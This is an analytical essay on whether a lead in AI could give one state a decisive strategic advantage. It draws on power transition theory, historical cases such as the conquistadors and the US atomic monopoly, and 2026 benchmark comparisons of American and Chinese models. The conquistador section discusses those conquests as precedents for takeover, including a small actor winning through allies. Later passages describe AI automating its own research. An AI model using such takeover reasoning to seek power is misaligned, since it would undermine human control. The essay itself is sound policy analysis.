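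Levy regards an attack by the rising state and a preventive attack by the declining one as separate ways a power transition can lead to war. He agrees with Chan's use of prospect theory to explain preventive attacks. According to this psychological theory, people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, which may be why leaders of declining states have sometimes gambled when they were very unlikely to succeed.

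### Allison's sixteen cases

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, popularized the subject in *Destined for War* (2017). He called the danger "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who wrote that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens made war inevitable. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, twelve of which ended in war.

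One of the four peaceful cases involved an abrupt shift in power. Portugal had led Europe in exploration for most of the fifteenth century, but its king refused to support Christopher Columbus. Columbus sailed for Spain instead, and his landfall in 1492 suddenly changed the balance between the two countries. They came close to war, but a papal ruling and the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494 divided the newly found lands between them. The case suggests that rivals can bargain even after a sudden shift, though Spain and Portugal had two continents to divide, and a technology that each side wants to deny to the other would be harder to divide.

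Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, objects that Allison never says how large or how fast a rise must be to count, so nobody else could reproduce his list of cases. Allison also chose pairs of states that were already rivals, which Hanania compares to watching the most aggressive people in a bar to learn how often any two strangers would fight. Much besides the balance of power has also changed since the sixteenth century, when nuclear weapons did not exist.

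The count depends heavily on which cases are included. Hanania notes that Allison's project has listed fourteen more candidates, of which only seven ended in war. Adding them all would give 19 wars in 30 cases. If war and peace were equally likely, there would be about a 4 per cent chance of 12 or more wars in 16 cases, but about a 10 per cent chance of 19 or more in 30. The longer list would therefore not meet the usual 5 per cent standard for showing that war is more likely than not. Among the cases since the mid-twentieth century, only one in seven led to war.

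*Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, sorts the original sixteen cases by whether alliances were involved. War followed in nine of the ten cases with alliances and in three of the six without. Alliances may well be part of the explanation, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than 10% of the time.

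Allison concedes that sixteen cases are too few to support claims about laws, but he has also written in the *Atlantic* that, judging by the historical record, war between the United States and China is "more likely than not". As Hanania points out, these claims conflict. The record gives reason to worry when one power overtakes another, but it doesn't provide a probability of war that can be applied to AI.

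### Ding's argument for diffusion

Writers on power transitions tend to assume that the country with the new technology becomes the stronger one. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines how that happens in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that if technology drove Britain's rise, he wanted to know how the inventions of the First Industrial Revolution made it the most productive economy. He said he was not trying to fully explain that rise.

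Ding argues that a country takes the lead through diffusion, the spread of a technology throughout its economy. He concentrates on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in almost every industry and prompt further inventions wherever people adopt them. They are crude and expensive at first. Firms have to redesign their factories, buy complementary equipment and train their staff before output rises much, and this takes decades. By then every advanced country knows about the invention, and the leader is the country that uses it in the most industries.

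Ding thinks one country adopts a technology faster than another mainly because it has a broad supply of ordinary engineering skill. A few laboratories can produce a breakthrough, but thousands of firms need people who can adapt it to their own work. Common technical standards and close links between universities and industry also help. A leading-sector theorist would look for the country that dominates the newest industry, whereas Ding would look at how well a country's older industries were using the new technology.

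Ding's first case is Britain from about 1780 to 1840. He credits its rise mainly to the mechanisation of many trades at once, rather than to the spectacular growth of cotton that most accounts emphasise, and he dates the main gains to the later decades of the period. Britain had more mechanics and toolmakers than its rivals who could install a machine, keep it running and adapt it for another trade, though those rivals had plenty of inventors and France had better engineering schools for its elite.

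From 1870 to 1914, Germany led the industries that relied most on science. It made the great majority of the world's synthetic dyes, and foreign chemists went there to train. Yet the United States became the most productive economy, so dominating a leading sector was not enough. American manufacturers took machine tools and interchangeable parts from gun-making and used them to make sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. They could hire from a growing number of engineering colleges, many of them undistinguished in research. American firms also had cheap raw materials and an enormous home market, so engineering skill does not fully explain the American lead. Electricity explains very little of it, because in 1900 electric motors supplied only about a twentieth of the power in American factories.

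Ding uses Japan as an example of a country that succeeded in a strategic industry without its economy overtaking America's. By the late 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and made most of the world's memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. But Japanese companies outside electronics were slower than American ones to put computers to use, and Japanese universities were slower to train software engineers. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, while Japan's remained weak. In explaining Japan's weak growth, most economists would give at least as much weight to the collapse of Japanese share and property prices after 1990 as to its slower adoption of computers and training of engineers.

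Ding's opponents can reasonably reply that, in the Japanese case, the United States still led in microprocessors and software, which were also leading sectors. There are only three cases, and scholars have some freedom to decide afterwards which technology was the important one, so the historical evidence is not enough to settle the argument. But Ding's theory better explains why the benefits generally came decades after the inventions. If early monopoly profits had made countries powerful, the benefits should have come soon after.

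On his account, AI favours the country that uses it most widely. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief (2026) similarly argues that AI has no single threshold that confers a decisive advantage and that the gains go to whoever first spreads it across industry. The piece puts China ahead, partly because China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations. Ding has argued that China is much better at innovation than at diffusion. Robots are a narrow measure of how well an economy absorbs new technology, so this evidence does not refute him, but the disagreement shows how hard it is to identify a leader in diffusion while the technology is still spreading.

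### What a sudden lead would have to change

All these writers had slow changes in mind. Power transition theorists usually say that parity lasts until the challenger is 20 per cent stronger than the state it has overtaken. If a challenger's economy grew three percentage points a year faster than the leader's, it would take between 13 and 14 years to go from 80 to 120 per cent of the size of the leader's. An intelligence explosion might shift the balance of power that far in months. Theories based on slow changes cannot rule out fast ones, but they help to identify what would have to be different for a fast one to happen.

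For a lead in AI to be decisive, population would have to matter much less. Organski and Kugler counted population as a source of power because people work, pay taxes and fight. If AI systems and robots could do most of the work and fighting, a country's population would no longer limit its strength, and a lead in computing power might make up for China's larger workforce. But the leading country would still have to build the machines, and China starts with far more factories.

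The delay that Ding describes would also have to shrink. AI could shorten it by doing engineers' work, such as redesigning production lines and writing software to connect new equipment to old. This is the strongest reason to think AI might differ from electricity, since no earlier technology could help with its own installation. But a shortage of engineers is only one cause of delay. Firms also have to replace equipment that still works, and managers have to trust the new methods. If AI cut the process from forty years to ten, the leader would gain a great deal, but its rivals would still have ten years to copy or obstruct it.

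Gilpin, Modelski and Thompson all assume that technology spreads to competitors. To keep its lead, an AI leader would have to prevent that spread or improve its systems faster than others could copy them. Unless the leader used a temporary monopoly to stop rivals from ever catching up, as Bostrom imagined, AI would be one more leading sector, giving the country that started it large profits and a strong position until others copied it.

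Nuclear weapons are the hardest thing to account for in these theories. Organski and Kugler concluded that nuclear arsenals had not changed the structure of power underlying international politics, and that states in nuclear confrontations did not behave as deterrence theory predicted. If so, a state's economic lead might be decisive if it were large enough, even if the state could not disarm its rival. That is hard to reconcile with North Korea. The theories of economic rise therefore explain at most how a state might gain a lead and turn it into power, not how it could overcome retaliation.

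### Whether a wider gap is safer

If the United States pulled far ahead in AI, some of these theorists would expect the risk of war to fall and others would expect it to rise.

| Account | What technology does | Effect of a widening lead |
|---|---|---|
| Power transition | Raises productivity | Safer, because a weaker challenger would lose |
| Gilpin | Changes the costs of control, then spreads | Safer for a time, until rivals catch up |
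| Leading sectors | Gives a temporary monopoly | Safer while the monopoly lasts |
| Copeland | Changes expectations | Dangerous if a state that can still fight foresees its own decline |
| Ding | Raises productivity through slow adoption | No prediction about war |

Power transition theorists such as Organski compare how strong two states are now. By their reasoning, an American breakthrough in AI should make war less likely, because it would move China away from parity. Copeland also considers how strong states expect to be, and a breakthrough would lead Chinese leaders to expect their position to get much worse. He applied his argument chiefly to dominant powers, because a weak state gains nothing by starting a war it will lose. But he thought that in a world with only two great powers, a state might attack even if it was merely the other's equal. His argument implies that the most dangerous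 time would be early in the breakthrough, when China could see what was coming and its forces were still a match for America's.

If China narrowed the American lead in AI, power transition theorists would worry because China would be approaching parity, and theorists of preventive war would worry because the United States would fear its own decline. Only balance-of-power theorists would be reassured, since they expect equals to deter each other. They fear a state so far ahead that nothing restrains it, and a decisive advantage would be the extreme case. Power transition theorists worry less about superiority, partly because they assume that a dominant state is satisfied with the order it built. Chan disputes this, arguing that the United States has often tried to change the existing order while it was dominant. If he is right, even an unassailable American lead might not bring peace.

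These theorists could usually use national output as a rough guide to who was ahead. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Washington and Beijing could each decide that the other was pulling away, which would give both of them Copeland's reason to fight at the same time, even if neither had gained anything yet.

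## Past technological leads, from colonial conquest to the atomic monopoly

A sudden lead in AI would be more like past wars and crises in which one side had weapons the other could not match than like decades of uneven economic growth. Some of those leads brought down empires, and others changed very little.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor, Atahualpa, that November. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, discussed both conquests in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He was responding to people who assume that taking over the world requires first becoming more powerful than everyone else combined.

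The Spaniards had steel, horses, guns and ships, but they also had many native allies. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés made his final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards were at most slightly more than 1 per cent of his army. The Tlaxcalans and other peoples joined him to overthrow the Aztecs. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too. In Peru, Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother, and Pizarro recruited from the losing side.

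Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed Cuitláhuac, the emperor who had succeeded Moctezuma. An epidemic probably also killed the Inca emperor whose death set off the civil war. Some of Kokotajlo's readers concluded that disease had contributed more to the conquests than weapons had. He replied that Europeans also made conquests in Africa and Asia, where disease had not helped them. His third example is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured Goa, Malacca and other ports around the Indian Ocean in the early sixteenth century. The ports gave Portugal a large share of the trade but no power over the great states inland, so its advantage was significant rather than decisive. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo reported that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

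A conqueror need not be more powerful than the rest of the world combined. But it is hard to judge how much technology contributed to the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, because disease and civil conflict also helped the Spanish. The victims also had no warning. Atahualpa came to meet Pizarro with thousands of mostly unarmed attendants, whereas Russia and China already watch American AI closely. An AI leader could still copy Cortés's method by offering a rival's neighbours a share of the victory, though they might be wary because the Tlaxcalans, who allied with Cortés, ended up under Spanish rule.

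### Omdurman

On 2 September 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army of about 25,000 under Herbert Kitchener fought roughly 50,000 Mahdists, the soldiers of an Islamic state in Sudan, outside their capital at Omdurman. The Mahdists charged across open ground towards machine guns, modern rifles, artillery and gunboats on the Nile. More than 10,000 Mahdists died and fewer than 50 of Kitchener's men, a ratio of over 200 to 1. That is more lopsided than the ratio Aschenbrenner cites for the 1991 Gulf War. The political result was also far greater, because Britain destroyed the Mahdist state and, formally in partnership with Egypt, ruled Sudan until 1956.

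British superiority over the Mahdists was decisive, and it lasted. But better weapons had not been enough fifteen years earlier, when the Mahdists wiped out an Egyptian army that had modern rifles and artillery, deep in country where it could not get water. Kitchener built a railway across the desert before he fought. The Mahdists could not manufacture machine guns, had no great power to supply them, and could not harm Britain itself. Ethiopia had been better placed in 1896. Its army had bought rifles and artillery from Europeans, and it beat an Italian invasion at Adwa so badly that the country stayed independent for another forty years.

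### HMS Dreadnought

Britain's naval breakthrough was much less valuable because its rivals at sea were industrial states. HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that entered service in December 1906, had ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. Germany's first comparable ship, the Nassau, followed in October 1909, so Britain's lead lasted less than three years.

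Germany could catch up quickly because it already had shipyards, steelworks and gunmakers, and because the idea was not secret. American and Japanese designers were working on similar ships before Dreadnought was launched. Dreadnought also made Britain's large fleet of older battleships obsolete, which let Germany compete from a more equal start. A new method of building AI could likewise make the current leader's data centres and models obsolete.

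Britain stayed ahead by building more ships. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916 it had 28 battleships of the new dreadnought type and Germany had 16. Its larger fleet let Britain blockade Germany but could not dislodge the German army from France and Belgium.

### The bombs, bombers and bases of 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and remained the only country with one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official figures for the US arsenal.

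| Year | Warheads | Total explosive power (megatons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers than the Department of Energy for 1945 to 1949: 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235. The department's count is probably more reliable, since its predecessors had custody of the bombs. In both series the arsenal is tiny until 1948. It peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

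American planners knew they had far fewer atomic bombs than their plans called for. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, to attack 66 Soviet cities. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the request excessive. By the official count, the American stockpile did not pass 123 until 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

The bombs were also hard to use. They came in parts, and about forty men needed two days to assemble one. A standard B-29 could not carry them. *How B-29 Crews Trained to Drop the Bomb*, in Air & Space Magazine, counts 65 modified bombers in the original programme, not all of which were still flying after the war. Later conversions raised the number to more than 120 by January 1949, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, but Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, still had only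 six teams to assemble bombs.

Distance was another obstacle. A B-29 flying from the United States could not reach most Soviet targets and return, so the plans relied on bases in countries such as Britain and Egypt. One alternative was one-way missions, which would have put up to 80 per cent of the targets within range. General Earle Partridge told a planning board in 1947 that expending the crew, the bomb and the aircraft together was the most economical choice. One bomber unit had a poster of two airmen with long white beards in the Ural Mountains, still awaiting rescue. Another general, Thomas Power, pointed out that the crews were not stupid and might change the plan on the way.

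Training was also poor. In January 1949, General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio. LeMay later said that not one crew completed the mission as planned.

### The Harmon report

In October 1948, the Secretary of Defense asked what an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would achieve. Six Army, Navy and Air Force officers, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, answered in May 1949. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, by Harmon, Rice and colleagues, examined a war plan called Trojan, which began with atomic attacks on 70 urban areas over about 30 days. The officers had orders to leave aside the chances of getting through Soviet defences, so their estimates assumed that every bomb would reach its target area.

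The committee expected the bombing to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently. It predicted that up to 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the target cities would die and another 4 million would be casualties. Oil refining would suffer especially badly, and aviation fuel would quickly run short. But the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' control. The committee thought most Soviet people would rally to their government.

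The Soviet army would still be able to advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Its strength would then decline as fuel and equipment ran out, but the committee could not say when, because that depended on the size of Soviet stockpiles.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff broadly accepted these conclusions. They added that the most important industries would suffer more than the average, and they regarded the predictions about morale as informed opinion. Those predictions are the weakest part of the report, since nobody had ever dropped dozens of atomic bombs on one country. But they have some support from the Second World War, in which the Soviet Union lost about 27 million people, ten times the committee's highest estimate of deaths, and kept fighting after Germany overran much of its industry.

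Rivalry between the services probably does not explain the committee's doubts, because Harmon came from the Air Force, which had the most to gain from a favourable answer. The committee still recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible. It considered atomic weapons the only means of doing serious damage quickly, and thought that using them early would reduce Allied casualties. In this report's terms, it expected a significant but not decisive advantage.

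### What the monopoly did not prevent

The American atomic monopoly had little visible effect on Stalin in Eastern Europe, where Soviet troops had driven out the Germans. Communists took full control of Poland, Romania and Hungary over the next few years, and of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. The Soviet Union also rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

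In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the land and water routes to West Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany and was occupied by American, British and French troops. *To Save a City*, a history of the crisis, blames Stalin and traces the blockade to existing plans for obstructing Western access. The United States sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, but these planes had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The Western powers supplied the city by air, and Stalin ended the blockade on 12 May 1949.

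The atomic monopoly may have made Stalin more careful. His forces harassed the Berlin airlift's transport aircraft but did not set out to shoot them down, and in 1946 he withdrew his troops from northern Iran under American and British pressure. But his country was exhausted, which would have been reason enough to avoid a war. Much of what he did was also too minor for an atomic threat to be believable. In January 1949, for example, the CIA passed on a report that the Soviets were using an international youth federation to infiltrate Western European armed forces.

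Some people wanted the United States to attack or threaten its rivals while the monopoly lasted. In early 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to build atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in April 1948 that the West should demand a Soviet withdrawal from Berlin and eastern Germany, and threaten to raze Soviet cities. Such a threat would have been compellence on a vital matter, and President Truman did not attempt it. In July he told his advisers that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people.

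Soviet espionage shortened the American atomic monopoly, but probably by only a year or two, because the Soviets still had to find uranium, build a reactor and make plutonium. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, both passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviets tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. In 1948 the CIA had considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. In October 1949 American intelligence agencies began work on an *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb*.

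The Soviet test ended the monopoly but not the American lead. By most outside estimates, the Soviet Union did not have 170 warheads until about 1955, about six years after the United States. The United States could not turn this lead into domination either. In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Norris (2013) lists later American advances, including the hydrogen bomb, longer-range missiles and greater accuracy, and observes that the Soviets eventually matched them all.

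### Too few weapons, too little will, or too large a Soviet army

The simplest explanation for what the monopoly failed to achieve is a shortage of bombs. This explanation works less well for 1949 than for 1946 and 1947, when the United States could not have destroyed most Soviet cities even if every bomber had got through. The shortage was also partly a choice. Scientists left Los Alamos after the war, and the government did not treat production as an emergency. Once the programme got more support, and tests in 1948 proved designs that got more power from the same material, the arsenal grew from 13 bombs to 170 in two years.

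Lack of will therefore explains some of the shortage, as well as Truman's refusal to threaten war. American voters wanted their soldiers home, and the Soviet Union had been an ally until 1945. But this reluctance is hard to separate from the losses expected in a war. Truman's planners expected to lose Paris, and he might have been bolder if he had believed that one ultimatum would free Eastern Europe.

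The Soviet army was the reason for that expectation. Western intelligence estimated that it had about 175 divisions, while the United States had very few ready to fight in Europe. Many of the Soviet divisions were well below full strength, and Stalin had sent most of his wartime soldiers home, so Western planners probably overestimated the threat, but they still had to plan for it. Even without an atomic bomb, Stalin could retaliate by sending his army into Western Europe, much as North Korea could retaliate today by shelling Seoul.

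In the last year of its atomic monopoly, the United States lacked a decisive advantage mainly because of the Soviet army. The Harmon committee expected Soviet troops to advance into Western Europe even if every American bomb reached its target. For the earlier years, the shortage of bombs is probably a sufficient explanation. Weak political will made both obstacles harder to overcome, but a more determined president would have faced them too.

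### Could a ruthless leader have won?

A leader indifferent to the consequences might have gone much further than Truman, building bombs at full speed from 1945 and attacking before the Soviets had any. Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way flights and carried no atomic weapons, so American cities were fairly safe. Even if the Soviet army had overrun Western Europe, it would have been short of fuel, and American factories could have kept making bombs. Even without such a war, the United States had 841 warheads by 1952. The aim could also have been narrower than conquest. Groves, for example, wanted only to stop other countries from building the bomb.

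That narrower plan was difficult because American planners knew little about where the Soviet atomic plants were, and many of their maps relied on photographs the Germans had taken during the war. The bombers also needed bases in Britain, whose government would have had to agree to a war that put its cities at risk. After winning, the United States would have had to occupy the largest country in the world or bomb it again whenever it started to rebuild a nuclear programme.

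A ruthless American leader could quite possibly have used the atomic monopoly to defeat the Soviet Union, but the war would have killed millions and devastated the allies it was meant to protect. Whether that counts as a decisive advantage depends on what the leader was willing to lose. The monopoly would have been more dangerous if Stalin had built the bomb first, because he also had the largest army in Europe. He could have threatened cities and then sent troops to occupy them. The American monopoly was not decisive, but the United States had a small army and a president who did not want a war, so its record does not show that a monopoly can never be decisive.

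### How far the nuclear analogy applies to AI

Writers on AI policy often compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because we also learn from understanding why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

The analogy holds best for the delay between an invention and usable power. The United States had the bomb in 1945 but took four years to build the minimum arsenal its planners called for. The first AI system able to design revolutionary weapons would also need factories to build them and forces trained to use them. The analogy also holds for espionage. Hatz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, important ideas would leak and rival AI projects would stay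 close behind.

Theft could damage a lead in AI more than it damaged the atomic monopoly. Fuchs gave the Soviets a bomb design, but they still needed years to produce the material for a bomb. A spy who stole the weights of an AI model, the numbers that encode what it has learned, would have the finished product, and the spy's country would need only enough computing power to run it. A rival with few chips might still be unable to run millions of copies, so control of hardware could preserve part of the lead.

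The most obvious difference between AI and the atomic bomb is that AI is a general-purpose technology. The bomb could only destroy a city or threaten to, so it was useless against a youth federation and out of proportion to the Berlin blockade. AI could help with spying, sabotage, propaganda, factory work and conventional war. A country with a lead in AI could apply pressure in small steps instead of having to choose between mass killing and doing nothing. It could also build up its conventional forces, which were America's weakness in 1949. These uses make a significant advantage much more likely than the atomic case would suggest, and they remove some of the restraints that held Truman back.

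AI may also improve itself. Plutonium did not help engineers design better reactors, and American production grew only as fast as they could expand it. If AI systems did most of the research on their successors, the leader might be several generations ahead by the time a rival copied its first such system. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and a delay of that length might be far too long in an intelligence explosion. But the atomic case also shows that a rival can refuse the leader's demands even when its arsenal is years behind in size and quality.

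Private companies lead AI development, whereas the American government owned the bomb from the start. The government might have to take control of AI systems, or persuade their owners to cooperate, before it could use them against anyone. Verification is also harder, since software gives off no radiation and inspectors cannot easily tell what a chip is doing. A leader trying to enforce a ban on rival projects might know as little about where they were as American planners knew about the location of Soviet atomic plants, unless its own AI could find them.

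The last difference, which works against the leader, is that its rivals already have nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had none in 1948 and was still recovering from the most destructive war in its history, yet it blockaded Berlin. Russia and China can now destroy American cities within an hour of a launch order. Truman did not have to worry about losing New York, but an American president with superintelligence would, unless AI could take that ability away from them.

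## How long an AI lead lasts and how it turns into power

To threaten a rival's nuclear forces with AI, the leading state would need systems well beyond the rival's and enough time to turn them into weapons. In 2026 the best American models were roughly half a year ahead of the best Chinese ones by most careful measures, and the American lead in chips and investment was larger. How much a half-year lead matters depends on how fast AI improves and how quickly factories and armed forces can use it.

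### The American lead in 2026

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap may since have narrowed. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated in mid-2026 that leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

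Estimates of the American lead over China can change within weeks. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the release with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. By mid-September, new American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best American model scored 65 points on the same index and the best Chinese one 47. Part of that difference came from a change in the tests. The article projected that the gap could grow to nine months.

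The American advantage in chips is larger and probably steadier. By Segal's figures, the United States had five times as much AI computing power as China in May 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin chip has 25 times the advertised peak speed of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT for running models, and about five times the memory bandwidth. China can partly compensate by using more chips, and it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that extra electricity is of little use without advanced chips and memory, which China lacks. Chinese companies have also rented American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The United States tightened the rules on such rentals in 2026, and the Chinese company Zhipu reportedly delayed new models as a result.

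Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global (2026). Segal's figure for 2024 was just over $109 billion. Private investment understates China's effort, because the Chinese state funds more of the country's AI industry, but the gap with American investment is too large for any plausible correction to close. The same Stanford report put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, which is hard to reconcile with a Chinese lag of eight months.

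### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI used a different set, fixed in advance, that included tasks developers could not have trained on.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (American) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
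| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 96% | 90% |
| Programming, public tasks (SWE-bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Programming, unpublished tasks (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is small on familiar tests where both get nearly full marks, and wide on the others. CAISI uses a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams to combine the results. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the difference between the two determines the model's odds of solving the task. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so the American model's odds were about 14 times as high.

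The same difference in ability can produce very different gaps in success rates, depending on how hard the task is. At those odds, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that the Chinese model solves half the time, a gap of 43 points. On an easier task that the Chinese model solves 95 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, a gap of less than five points.

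There is reason to distrust headlines about gaps of a few per cent. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison in which a newer DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI leads disappear within months, because the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. His figures come from an earlier edition of the AI Index, which used ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The zero point on that rating scale is arbitrary, so a percentage difference means very little. Abiri may still be right that leads are short, but the gap in months is better evidence for this.

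Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every generation of models with one set of tests, because each test is designed for the models of its time. Once the leader has nearly full marks on an old test, its score can barely rise, so the follower can only catch up on that test.

Researchers who agree on models' scores can still disagree about the length of a lead, because there are several ways to convert scores into time. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models appear at intervals, so the leader may never have released one that exactly matches the follower's score. An analyst can use the nearest leading model above that score or the nearest below it, or fit a trend line. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download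 and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points on its index. But it also found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months.

The gap also varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in cybersecurity than Epoch AI's average for open-weight models. British and American testers asked Kimi K3 to write working attacks on 41 flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages, a week after reports that the model had erased the American lead. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. Cyberattack matters more to a decisive advantage than competition mathematics, so the military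 lead was probably longer than the general one.

All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. An American or a Chinese company might have a much better system than any it has released. The best unreleased system matters most to a state planning to use AI as a weapon, and outsiders know least about it.

### How a lead could grow

A six-month lead would matter more if AI systems did most AI research. A country's research effort would then depend on how many copies of its best system it could run, which its supply of chips would limit. China has about as many gifted researchers as the United States but a fraction of the computing power, so automating research would turn a fairly even contest into one that strongly favors the United States. The leader could also sell its AI's services and use the income to buy chips to run more automated researchers.

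Whether AI progress speeds up or slows down once AI does the research depends on how hard each new improvement is to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express this condition in terms of r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, who then work on the next improvement. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes less time than the last if r is greater than one, and more time if r is less than one. Published estimates fall on both sides of one, and they come from a period when people did the research. Researchers also need chips for experiments, so a larger automated workforce might spend much of its time waiting for results.

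Evidence from 2026 shows AI doing a growing share of AI development. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. In a September post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though its own models made the ratings. The testing group METR measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates by UK AISI and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

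None of this shows that progress has become self-sustaining. Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models that reason at length before answering. If automated research were already speeding up further research, the line should have begun to curve upwards. Spending on chips also rose steeply over the same period and could account for much of the progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues ran two tests in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that research was still limited by judgement about what to try and what to believe, and no longer by coding.

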